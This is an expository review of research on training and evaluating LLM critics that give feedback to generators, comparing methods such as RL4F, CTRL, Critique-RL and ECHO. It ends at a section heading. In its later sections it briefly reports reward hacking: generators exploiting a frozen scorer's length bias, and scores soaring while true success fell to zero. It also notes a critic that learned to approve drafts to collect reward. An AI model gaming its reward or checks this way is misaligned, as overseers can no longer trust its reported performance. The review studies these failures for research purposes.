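Noise in a reward is more dangerous than noise in a comment, because the reward determines which answers become more probable. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyses when noise from imperfect checkers, such as incomplete unit tests, only slows reinforcement learning and when it reverses it. A checker that accepted wrong equations more often than right ones would train a generator to write wrong equations. Random comments could not do this to REFINER's generator, because its training target was always the correct equation.

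The heavy-noise experiment also offers a way to check whether the feedback caused the 5.7-point improvement in first attempts. Above 75% noise, the generator trains on the same problems, with its own wrong drafts and the same number of rounds, but the comments contain very little useful information. If it still reached about 39.8% without a critic, the improvement would have come from the extra training, whereas a fall back to 34.1% would point to the feedback. Paul and colleagues conclude that training with a noisy critic is "still beneficial", but they do not tie this conclusion to a noise level. A benefit at moderate noise would be unsurprising, since most comments would still be useful. The 5.7 points are therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much the comments themselves improved first attempts.

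### Changing only the comment

Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether a comment's content matters. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote responses for the creative-writing benchmark WritingBench, then revised each one under four conditions. The revision instructions, settings, automatic evaluator and model weights stayed the same, so any difference between conditions came from the feedback. The original responses averaged 72.33 out of 100.

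| Feedback | Score after revision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the response | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| Generic critique, the same for every response | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Critique of a different response | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Critique of this response | 75.11 | +2.78 |

For the last two rows, Kim and colleagues used critiques from a critic they had trained to advise this particular generator. They counted every revision, including those that made a response worse.

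The matched critique beat the best control, a generic request to improve clarity, relevance and so on, by 1.77 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because scores varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 when Kim and colleagues repeated other WritingBench evaluations with fresh outputs. Still, the generic request alone produced more than a third of the matched critique's 2.78-point gain. It accounted for an even larger share of the gain from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model without special training as a critic. Critiques from that model raised scores by 1.49 points, only 0.48 more than the generic request, so an experiment that compared only drafts and revisions would have overstated the benefit of its specific advice by a factor of three.

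Advice meant for another response did only 0.42 points worse than no advice, a smaller effect than REFINER's noise test might suggest. One likely reason is that the mismatch is easy to spot. A critique of a love poem makes little sense next to a business report, whereas "The operator in #0 is incorrect" looks plausible beside any equation. Qwen3-8B also had not trained on an infallible critic, and it was prompted to use the critique as guidance while staying faithful to the original request.

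On some tasks, the whole benefit of a feedback loop can come from giving the model another try. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several levels of feedback on puzzles with a "Repeat" condition, which saved a model's progress and prompted the model again. Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5-mini both reached their best score, 18%, under "Repeat", although Gemini also reached 18% with feedback and a different prompt. GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of the puzzles when the feedback included suggestions. But when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, its score fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. The effect of the feedback's content therefore depended on both the model and the prompt.

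### Larger critics and larger generators

Kim and colleagues tested whether a larger critic improves the loop as much as a larger generator, using 1,000 WritingBench prompts and again without training anything. In one set of comparisons, they kept the draft and the revising generator fixed and replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion. In the other, they kept the draft and the critique fixed and replaced the revising generator with a larger model of the same family. A judge also rated adherence, or how fully each revision carried out the critique. The table shows the changes on a 10-point scale.

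| Generator | Larger critic: quality gain | Larger critic: adherence | Larger generator: quality gain | Larger generator: adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.06 | −0.17 | +0.38 | +1.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.09 | −0.22 | +0.31 | +1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.13 | +0.04 | +0.56 | +1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.15 | +0.01 | +0.32 | +1.09 |

Replacing the generator improved the revisions two to six times as much as replacing the critic. When the judge saw the comments without the revision, it consistently rated the larger critics' comments as better. However, the generators did not follow those comments more closely, and both Qwen generators in the table followed them less.

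A martial-arts story shows how better advice can have less effect. The smaller critic suggested adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the generator, Qwen3-8B, made most of these changes. The larger critic proposed a redesign in which the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue would fit together. Its critique was rated higher than the smaller critic's (9.00 against 8.33), but the revision's adherence to it was rated lower (3.50 against 8.75), because the generator adopted a few symbols and left the rest of the plot unconnected. In another case, the task was to write a love poem of 12 to 16 lines, and the larger critic proposed new line lengths, imagery and a seasonal arc. The revision used some of the images but grew to 17 lines. Kim and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the mismatch, so they don't show how common it is.

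The comparison of generators is weak because all the drafts came from the smaller model, and a larger model could presumably improve them without any critique. Kim and colleagues ran their no-critique control only with Qwen3-8B, so the table does not show whether a larger model uses feedback better or simply writes better. This problem affects the adherence scores less, though a model that writes well will also fix some of the criticised weaknesses by accident.

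*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes the missing control by having a large and a small model each revise flawed responses both with and without external feedback. A judge decided whether each revision resolved the issue described in the feedback. The test used 2,000 synthetic cases, built by corrupting responses to 500 hard prompts in four ways, and 1,000 that were more natural. The last column in the table is the improvement divided by the share of issues that remained without feedback.

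| Cases | Model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Improvement as a share of remaining issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Synthetic | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Natural | Large | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Natural | Small | 26% | 53% | 36% |

The small model gained more percentage points from feedback, but the large model had less left to fix because it found many of the problems by itself. Relative to what remained, feedback helped the large model more, and the difference was greatest on natural cases. So although the percentage-point result seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, both studies fit the view that stronger generators make better use of comments, even though they need them less often. The measure favours feedback in general, though, because a model without it has to guess which issue the judge will check.

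REFINER's results suggest that a larger generator has less of an advantage when the comments are easy to carry out. Its large generator beat the small one by 12.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning, by 6.6 with the trained critics and by only 2.1 with oracle critics. A 220-million-parameter model can often carry out an oracle comment on an equation because the comment requires only one small change, such as a different operator, but few critiques of creative writing are so simple.

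### How far nearly perfect feedback can help

Even an excellent critic will leave errors behind if generators often fail to carry out its advice. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many errors remain. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models on nine tasks with definite answers, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science, trivia and multiplication. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini acted as the critic and wrote a comment, and the generator tried again, for up to ten rounds. The critic could see the correct answer, the generator's earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a worked solution.

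Jiang and colleagues instructed the critic not to reveal the answer in its comments, and a filter replaced any answer it revealed anyway with "[masked]". The generator therefore received close to the best advice possible short of the solution. The models never revised correct answers, so the damage rate was zero.

The feedback helped a great deal. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But progress usually slowed sharply after two to four rounds, and the models stopped short of the accuracy they would have reached by acting on all the good advice they received, a target that already allows for faulty comments. Even the best models ended 15 to 25% below this target on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both versions of Claude came close to perfect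 accuracy on ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model exceeded 20% when the digits stood for base-16 numbers.

Jiang and colleagues then used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify why problems remained unsolved, based on the exchanges between Claude and the critic. It classified 62.8% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the task and version, as "feedback resistance", a failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. On TriviaQA, it attributed about 72% to resistance and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. Some of the percentages are based on very few problems. For example, Claude with extended thinking had 85.7% of its GPQA errors in one category and 14.3% in another, which is what a split of six to one would produce.

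"Resistance" also covers two different failures. A model may lack the knowledge to use the feedback, or it may repeat an answer that the feedback has ruled out. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama-4-Scout answered wheat. The critic said that this was the mistake and advised it to look for the cereal whose yields improved first, but Scout answered wheat again. Part of the failure may be that Scout didn't know enough history to use the hint, but it could still have picked a different option.

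The multiple-choice tasks make the second kind of failure easy to see. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to one or two options that had already failed. GPQA questions have four options, so a generator that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, well within the ten rounds, even if it understood none of the comments.

They tried to break this habit by changing how the models sampled their answers. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round, which makes less likely tokens more common, produced more varied answers but barely improved accuracy. A stronger method had the model write 25 answers, discarded any it had already tried and picked one of the rest at random. This improved accuracy, but it stayed below the target on every task. When all 25 answers were old, the method had to reuse one. On a four-option question, that is almost the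 only way a model could keep failing after the fourth attempt, which suggests that the models strongly favoured their first answers.

Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause and mainly found explanations that did not fit:

- **Confidence.** A model's average token probability predicted whether its first answer was right, but not how much it would improve with feedback.
- **Familiarity.** Llama-3.3 was no more or less stubborn about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages, which had probably appeared more often in its training data.
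- **Complexity.** Llama-4-Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although its first attempts were worse (0.9% right against 2.2%).
- **Unusually hard questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. All three failed on only 2 of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them left unsolved, though on AIME the figure was 5 of 14.

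These tests rule out simple versions of each explanation, mostly for Llama models. The last test is the least convincing, because a question counts as shared only if all three models fail on it, including Maverick, the strongest. Maverick ended with 96.5% of GPQA questions right, so the overlap would have been small even if the weaker models had failed on every question Maverick got wrong.

None of these experiments changed the models' weights. Jiang and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the most promising remedy, but they couldn't test it thoroughly because training such large models was too expensive. REFINER is a small-scale precedent. Its generator had trained on thousands of problems with oracle comments, but it still got 34.0% of the equations wrong after three rounds with the same kind of oracle at test time.

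## Experiments that train the critic while the generator stays fixed

When a generator fails to use good feedback, researchers can train the generator or, as in the experiments in this section, keep it fixed and train the critic. REFINER's critic learned to describe artificial mistakes, but its training never tested whether a generator could use the descriptions. Later experiments rewarded the critic when the generator's revision turned out well.

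### Why prompting a model to criticise itself was not enough

A generator can act as its own critic without any training. In Self-Refine, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model answers a question, comments on its answer and rewrites it. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often made their answers worse when nobody told them whether the answers were right. Many of the gains in earlier papers had come from using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising.

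Work from 2026 mostly agrees. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) still describes self-correction without outside feedback as often failing on reasoning and planning. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran Self-Refine on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Three rounds of critique took seven calls to the model instead of one. In five of the six combinations of model and test, the final accuracy was exactly the same as with a single answer, and in the sixth it fell from 61.3% to 58.7%. Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, which retries only when the model judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model approved every answer it gave, although more than half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong.

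Self-correction works better when a model can check its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on satisfiability problems, which require assigning true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only takes substitution. One revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the same model corrected 12.75% of the answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, lowering its accuracy by half a point. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a second independent attempt, so some of the gains may have come from trying again.

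Stronger prompting doesn't solve the problem. Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their answers to yes/no reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. Wordings that pushed harder for a change increased the damage to correct answers more than the repair of wrong ones. Tayal and colleagues call the underlying problem circularity, because a critic that shares the generator's blind spots will miss the same errors.

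### Rewarding a comment for the revision it produces

In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a separate critic to comment on drafts by GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. They treated GPT-3 as fixed because outside users could not easily retrain such models. The critic, which was less than a two-hundredth the size of GPT-3, learned to write comments first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning with PPO. At each reinforcement learning step, the critic commented on a draft and GPT-3 revised the draft. The critic's reward was the revision's similarity to a reference answer.

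The simplest of their three tasks was to sort up to 12 words alphabetically.

| Feedback given to GPT-3 | Lists sorted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 63.7 |
| Critic after supervised fine-tuning only | 38.9 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 66.1 |
| The fixed sentence "Improve the answer." | 65.9 |
| Correct feedback | 75.9 |

The supervised critic made the results much worse. It had learned from lists that a program had corrupted, for instance by removing or repeating a word, and GPT-3's real mistakes were different. REFINER's critic ran the same risk, but its comments helped. Reinforcement learning trained the RL4F critic on GPT-3's actual drafts and recovered 27 points. But the trained critic beat the fixed sentence by only 0.2 points, or two lists out of 1,000, so the sorting task gives no real evidence that the content of the critic's comments helped.

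The trained critic's advantage was larger when GPT-3 had to plan everyday activities. On a 100-point measure of word overlap with a reference plan, GPT-3's plans scored 22.1 with the trained critic, 15.8 with the fixed sentence and 40.7 with human comments. Like the BLEU reward in REFINER's baseline, this score measures resemblance to a reference rather than correctness. It was also part of the critic's training reward.

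### How CTRL trains a critic for programs

Programming allows a more exact reward, because a program either passes all of a problem's tests or doesn't. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward in a method called CTRL. The generator is the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and the critic starts as a copy of it. Each critique contains an analysis of the draft, suggestions for improving it and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The critic is prompted not to write the solution itself.

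The first training critiques needed some outside help. On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, the untrained model's critiques raised the share of programs that passed from 7.88% to only 8.36%. When the model could see the test results while writing its critiques, the figure was 11.76%. Xie and colleagues therefore ran drafts for their 18,820 training problems against the tests and turned each result into a hint:

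- If the draft passed every test, the hint recommended brief praise.
- If it failed every test, the hint recommended a fresh start.
- If it passed some tests, the hint gave a failing input with the expected and actual outputs.
- If it crashed, the hint gave the faulty code and the error message.

Xie and colleagues had the model write critiques with the hint in its prompt, and discarded any that mentioned it. They then fine-tuned the critic to produce the remaining critiques from the problem and the draft alone. The critic's verdicts improved, but revised accuracy was still 8.36%, because a damage rate of 3.03% mostly offset the repair rate of 3.52%.

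The second stage uses GRPO. The critic writes eight critiques of the same draft, and the generator revises the draft once under each. A critique earns a reward of 1 if its revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Comparing critiques of the same draft prevents easy problems from making their critiques look good. The generator may still find the fix despite poor advice, so Kim and colleagues object that a good final answer does not prove the critique caused it. Over many drafts, though, this luck should mostly slow the learning rather than push it in a consistent direction.

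Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but its value function could not predict reliably how much a critique would help.

### What the CTRL critic achieved

The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all tests, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. Repair and damage rates are for CodeContests.

| Critic | Rounds | CodeContests | Repair | Damage | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
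| None | 0 | 7.88 | – | – | 30.54 | 77.83 |
| Untrained copy | 1 | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 32.14 | 77.83 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 | 32.32 | 77.46 |
| CTRL | 1 | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 33.21 | 78.84 |
| Untrained copy | 5 | 9.21 | 3.76 | 2.42 | 29.64 | 76.03 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 12.48 | 7.03 | 2.42 | 32.86 | 74.60 |
| CTRL | 5 | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 | 33.39 | 78.68 |

The paper's abstract reports relative improvements of up to 106.1%. That figure comes from CodeContests, where the share of problems solved rose from 7.88% to 16.24% after five rounds, a gain of 8.36 points. CodeContests has 165 test problems, so the number solved rose from 13 to about 27. Five rounds added only 2.85 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and 0.85 points on MBPP+, which covers basic programming.

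Training roughly doubled the critic's repair rate in one round and halved its damage rate. GPT-4o's critiques repaired about as many programs as the trained critic's but damaged more than twice as many. The trained critic also matched the 11.76% that the untrained model reached with test results, though it saw none during evaluation.

Although the critic had trained only on single rounds, repeating the loop raised accuracy on CodeContests from 11.76% after one round to 14.18% after two, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five, while the damage rate stayed below 1%. With the other critics, repetition sometimes did harm. After five rounds with GPT-4o's critiques, the generator had broken 7.57% of the MBPP+ programs. The loop stops when the critic calls a program correct, so wrongly rejecting a working program exposes it to another revision.

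The revisions also ran more slowly. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of them exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.54% of the first drafts. One critique that Xie and colleagues print may show why. The draft had counted certain substrings quickly but incorrectly, and the critic advised checking every possible substring with nested loops, which gives the right count but takes much longer on large inputs.

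Xie and colleagues then gave the critic's advice to GPT-4o, a stronger generator not used in the critic's training. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's score rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round and 25.45% after five. On LiveCodeBench, it rose from 32.32% to 34.11% after five rounds, but it reached 35.54% with critiques from the untrained copy. The change on MBPP+ was 0.27 points. The evidence that this training helps a weaker critic guide a stronger generator therefore comes almost entirely from CodeContests.

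### Why Critique-RL rewards the verdict separately

Xi and colleagues examined what a critic learns when its reward depends only on the generator's answers. They trained critics on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter generator and compared three rewards:

| Draft → revision | Revision is right | Change in correctness | Extra credit for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
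| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the critic for correct revisions lowered the damage rate but hardly raised the repair rate. The critic became too conservative and encouraged the generator to keep its answers. One likely reason is that about two thirds of the drafts were already correct, so the critic could earn the reward on them just by approving them. To earn it on a wrong draft, the critic had to identify the error and give useful advice, and the generator had to carry out that advice.

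Rewarding the change in correctness had the same effect, as expected from the table. For a right draft, both rewards give the critic one point more for keeping it right than for breaking it. For a wrong draft, the two rewards are identical. The rewards differ only according to whether the draft was right, which the critic cannot influence, so on average they push its weights in the same direction.

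Extra credit for repairs caused the opposite problem. A repair earned the critic a full point and breaking a right answer lost it only 0.2, so the critic learned to recommend changes too readily. The repair rate rose, but the damage rate did not fall much. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

Critique-RL therefore trains the two skills in order. In the first stage, the critic earns 1 when its verdict on the draft is correct and 0 otherwise, and the revision plays no part. The second stage maximises

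reward = (1 if the revision is right) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right) − β₂ × (drift from the first-stage critic)

where drift measures how far the critic's output probabilities have moved, and β₁ and β₂ are weights. With β₁ = 0.2, the value in the paper's main text, a critic that correctly rejects a draft earns 0.2 even if the generator fails to fix it, and 1.2 if the generator succeeds. An appendix instead says that Xi and colleagues chose β₁ = 0.9, though accuracy varied little among the nearby values they tested there.

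### Critique-RL's results

Before training any critics, Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the generators on about 22,000 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions, then froze the generators. The table shows accuracy before feedback and after one round with each critic. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The results in the CTRL column come from Xi and colleagues' own run of that method.

| Generator and test | No critic | Supervised critic | CTRL | Critique-RL |
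|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH | 36.9 | 44.2 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 66.0 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 75.9 |
| 3B, AQuA | 50.0 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 56.7 |
| 7B, MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 87.7 |
| 7B, AQuA | 63.4 | 59.4 | 65.0 | 65.7 |

Critique-RL had the highest score in every row, and its verdicts improved most. On MATH with the smaller generator, the supervised critic's verdicts were right 66.5% of the time, barely better than the 63.1% a critic would get by rejecting every answer. CTRL reached 69.3% and Critique-RL 82.8%.

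The critic's advice also improved. When a checker judged whether answers were correct and the critic only gave advice, the same generator scored 48.4% on MATH with the supervised critic, 50.2% with CTRL and 53.3% with Critique-RL.

Critique-RL scored 48.6% on MATH. Removing the first stage lowered this to 47.6%, and removing the second lowered it to 45.9%. The AQuA results are less reliable. When Xi and colleagues replaced the second stage's revision reward with the change in correctness, the AQuA score fell from 56.7% to 53.9%. The two rewards should favour the same critiques, so this difference of nearly three points may be chance. The 0.7-point lead over CTRL in the last row of the table is much smaller, so it may be chance too.

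On very hard problems, the critic still approved many wrong answers. In a separate experiment on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the generator answered 6.67% of the problems correctly, and only 30.1% of the trained critic's verdicts were right, so the critic must have approved at least two thirds of the wrong answers. Revision raised the generator's accuracy from 6.67% to 8.5%.

### What a fixed generator can reveal

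The generator is the same in every column of the table, so differences in score between critics come from the critics themselves. The gain over "no critic" also includes the benefit of a second attempt. With the 3-billion-parameter generator on MATH, the supervised critic provided 7.3 points of the 11.7-point gain, and reinforcement learning added the other 4.4. Xi and colleagues did not test a fixed request such as RL4F's "Improve the answer", so a second attempt without specific advice might have produced some of the 7.3 points.

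Another of their experiments makes this more plausible. They paired their critics with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, on university-level questions from TheoremQA. Critique-RL raised the model's accuracy from 21.6% to 30.4%. The supervised critic raised it to 29.8%, even though only 24.4% of its verdicts were right. So most of the improvement did not depend on the critic's ability to recognise wrong answers.

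Because the generator stays fixed, its first-attempt accuracy cannot change, so a user without the critic gains nothing. These experiments also don't show whether training the generator would have worked better, or whether the critic's advice would still suit a generator that was also being trained.

Xi and colleagues ran one comparison with training the generator, using the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 49.8%. The self-correction training of Kumar and colleagues raised it to 56.5% after a second attempt, and Critique-RL reached 58.4% with the generator frozen. However, training can produce much better generators at this size. Mirzaei measured 67.9% for single answers from the developer's instruction-trained version of the same model, without a critic. That figure is for MATH-500, a subset of the problems, but the difference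 is large. Critique-RL beat two particular training runs, but this doesn't show that training a critic is better than training a generator.

### Critique or more samples at the same cost

A round of feedback adds a critique and a revision to the draft. The same computing power could instead produce several independent answers, from which a program picks the most common. Xi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH, allowing three independent answers for each sequence of draft, critique and revision. The generator trained with ordinary reinforcement learning produced the independent answers.

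| Sequences with Critique-RL | Accuracy (%) | Independent answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.40 | 3 | 52.39 |
| 2 | 59.10 | 6 | 55.04 |
| 4 | 65.91 | 12 | 56.75 |

A single sequence with the trained critic beat a vote among 12 independent answers. Both methods produced the same number of texts, though their total length may differ because a critique can be longer or shorter than a solution. The comparison also used the same weak generator as the previous one.

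Mirzaei matched the number of tokens written and found the opposite for untrained self-critique. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below voting on GSM8K and 6.3 points below it on MATH-500. In another test, each model chose the best of eight answers it had written. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model's choices scored 17.3 points below a vote among the same answers, while the 7-billion-parameter model's choices scored only 1.3 points below, a difference that chance could explain. The two studies suggest that a critic has to learn to judge answers before its advice helps more than extra samples. A firmer conclusion would require comparing trained and untrained critics with the same generator and counting all their tokens.

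For programs, Xie and colleagues compared critique with independent sampling only in a simulation. They assumed that the generator fixes 30% of its wrong programs in each round with a strong critic and 15% with a weak one. In their real experiment on CodeContests, the generator fixed about 5% of its wrong programs in the first round with the trained critic (4.73 ÷ 92.12), so the simulated advantage over sampling may not hold in practice. A real test would also need a way to choose among the samples. A simple vote wouldn't work, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Using the critic's verdicts to choose would show whether its written advice adds anything beyond its ability to recognise a correct program.

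## Experiments that train the generator and the critic together

A critic trained for a fixed generator learns which mistakes that generator makes, but those mistakes change if the generator is learning too. Suppose a generator often picks the wrong operator in problems like the one about Jack's pens, and a critic learns to catch this. After more training, the generator gets nearly every operator right, and its remaining errors come from misreading who gave pens to whom. A frozen critic that still comments on operators is no longer useful, and it can do harm if it objects to a correct one.

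REFINER avoided this problem during training by using an oracle critic, which cannot go out of date. Without an answer key, the usual remedy is to keep training the critic on the generator's latest output, as DeepSeek did with the proof checker for its mathematical model DeepSeekMath-V2. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues for updating judges too, because a fixed judge has to score outputs that are less and less like those it learned from.

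### How ECHO trains both models

*No More Stale Feedback*, posted online in January 2026, introduced ECHO, a co-training method for agents, which are generators that act in an environment over many steps. The four test environments are WebShop (a simulated shopping website), ALFWorld (household chores described in text), SciWorld (simulated science experiments) and DeepSearch (answering questions by searching for documents). A draft here is a whole attempt at a task, including every action and its result. The generator and the critic start from the same model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen2.5-7B.

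For each task, one training step goes as follows:

1. The generator makes one attempt, and the environment's official scoring gives it a score s₀ between 0 and 1.
2. The critic reads the task, the attempt and the score, and writes eight separate critiques.
3. The generator makes eight new attempts, one for each critique, and each receives a score s₁.
4. GRPO updates the generator on the eight new attempts and the critic on the eight critiques.

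The new attempts are revisions only in a loose sense, because the generator receives the task and the critique but not its earlier attempt. The critic is also instructed not to mention details of that attempt, so it gives general advice, such as checking an item's size and colour before buying it.

### ECHO's reward for the critic

The simplest reward for a critique would be the improvement in score, s₁ − s₀. ECHO's developers objected that the last few points are the hardest to gain, so a critic with this reward has too little reason to look for subtle flaws in good attempts. They gave each small improvement a weight of 1/(1 − s + h), which grows as the score s approaches 1. The constant h stops the weight from becoming infinite. Adding up the weighted improvements between s₀ and s₁ gives the critic's reward:

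∫ ds/(1 − s + h) = ln((1 − s₀ + h)/(1 − s₁ + h))

The experiments use h = 0.1, so raising the score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic ln(1.00/0.95), or about 0.05. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns ln(0.20/0.15), or about 0.29. If the score falls, the critic loses as much as it would have earned for a rise between the same two values.

GRPO removes much of this difference. All eight critiques respond to the same attempt, so they share the same s₀, and the s₀ term cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation then puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale. After these steps, the two rewards differ only in how they space the scores within each group. If three revisions score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the step from 0.9 to 1.0 makes up 20% of the range under the simple reward and 39% under ECHO's. When every attempt scores either 0 or 1, as on ALFWorld, the two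 rewards produce identical updates.

ECHO compares the rewards in the two environments that give partial scores. Using the simple reward lowered the final score from 90.0 to 86.7 on WebShop and from 82.9 to 78.6 on SciWorld. The paper says the drop is larger on WebShop because the generator is closer to a perfect score there, but its figures show a larger drop on SciWorld. On SciWorld, co-training with the simple reward also did no better than training without a critic, which scored 79.1.

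### What ECHO achieved

The table compares ECHO with ordinary GRPO and with a run in which the critic stayed frozen. All scores are for Qwen3-4B on a 100-point scale.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 20.3 | 7.8 |
| GRPO without a critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
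| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

Reinforcement learning itself produced most of the improvement over the untrained model, and ECHO added another 7.3 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 74.1 to 79.0. Each training step took 11% to 25% longer with ECHO than with GRPO, mostly because the prompts with critiques were longer.

These results also suggest that training a critic does not replace training the generator. RCO, an earlier method that trains only the critic, averaged 20.2 in the same environments, where the critic's advice could do little for a generator that had hardly learned to act.

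*No More Stale Feedback* does not say whether the generator had a critic during the final tests, but it says that the evaluation followed each benchmark's official protocol, which suggests a single attempt without one. If there was a critic, the scores would overstate what a user could expect, because ECHO's critic reads the official score of the first attempt, which a user would not have. If there was no critic, the generator had internalised feedback, even though it learned only from attempts made with a critique in the prompt. It may have helped that the critic's prompt requires it to return only "none" when an attempt has already earned full marks. As the generator improved, more of its training attempts would therefore have started from a prompt with no real advice, much like a first attempt.

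### Did ECHO's frozen critic go out of date?

ECHO tested whether errors change during training by running early, middle and late versions of the generator on the same held-out tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short diagnosis of each failure, and a second model converted the diagnoses into points on a map, with similar diagnoses close together. On WebShop and DeepSearch, the failures from each phase of training formed clusters that moved as training went on. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, the failures were more scattered and the phases partly overlapped. The maps are good evidence that errors changed, but they don't show whether an older critic could still have diagnosed the new ones.

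The co-trained critic's advice also changed. Early in training on WebShop, 62% of its critiques gave general guidance and 13% identified a precise error. Late in training, the figures were 9% and 42%. With the critic's advice, a second set of attempts scored 6.5 points higher than the first early in training and 7.5 points higher late in training. Without the advice, the gain was less than 1 point. The co-trained critic thus stayed useful as the generator improved. The ECHO paper reports only the frozen critic's effect on training, not the same measurement of its advice, which would have tested staleness directly.

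The frozen critic helped on DeepSearch, where it produced half of ECHO's 14-point gain, but did the most harm on SciWorld, where the generator scored 10.6 points lower than one trained without a critic. ECHO's developers suggest that the generator followed redundant or irrelevant advice. In REFINER, random comments during training did little damage because the target was always the correct equation. An ECHO generator has no such target and learns only from attempts made after a critique, so bad advice affects every attempt it learns from.

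Staleness is only one possible reason for the frozen critic's poor results. The critic was apparently the untrained starting model, which had never learned to give useful advice in these environments, so its advice may have been poor from the beginning. Freezing a critic partway through co-training would distinguish the two explanations. The pattern across environments also does not fit well with staleness as the main cause, since freezing lowered performance most on SciWorld (14.3 points), where errors shifted less clearly than on WebShop. The best evidence for staleness is WebShop's training curve, on which the frozen-critic run looked strong early and then slowed. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so differences of one or two points mean little.

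Experiments with frozen scoring models, which give a number instead of advice, show that a frozen critic doesn't always go out of date as the generator trains. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used such a model as the only reward and later applied it to outputs from across 310 training steps. In every stable run, its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones showed no significant trend. But when the generator trained on the raw score, it exploited the model's remaining length bias, and the generator's performance eventually declined. Converting the score to a yes or no kept training stable.

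*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a much worse failure. The generator's updates follow the scoring model's own gradient, so they push the generator directly toward outputs that score higher. With the scoring model frozen, its score for the training batch rose from about 3 to over 80 while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Retraining the scoring model on the generator's latest output prevented this, but starting with a better scoring model did not.

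A frozen critic that only advises carries less risk than a frozen model that sets the reward. If ECHO's critic gives outdated advice, the environment still scores the resulting attempts correctly, and the critic's approval doesn't increase the generator's reward.

### Kim and colleagues' reward for usable advice

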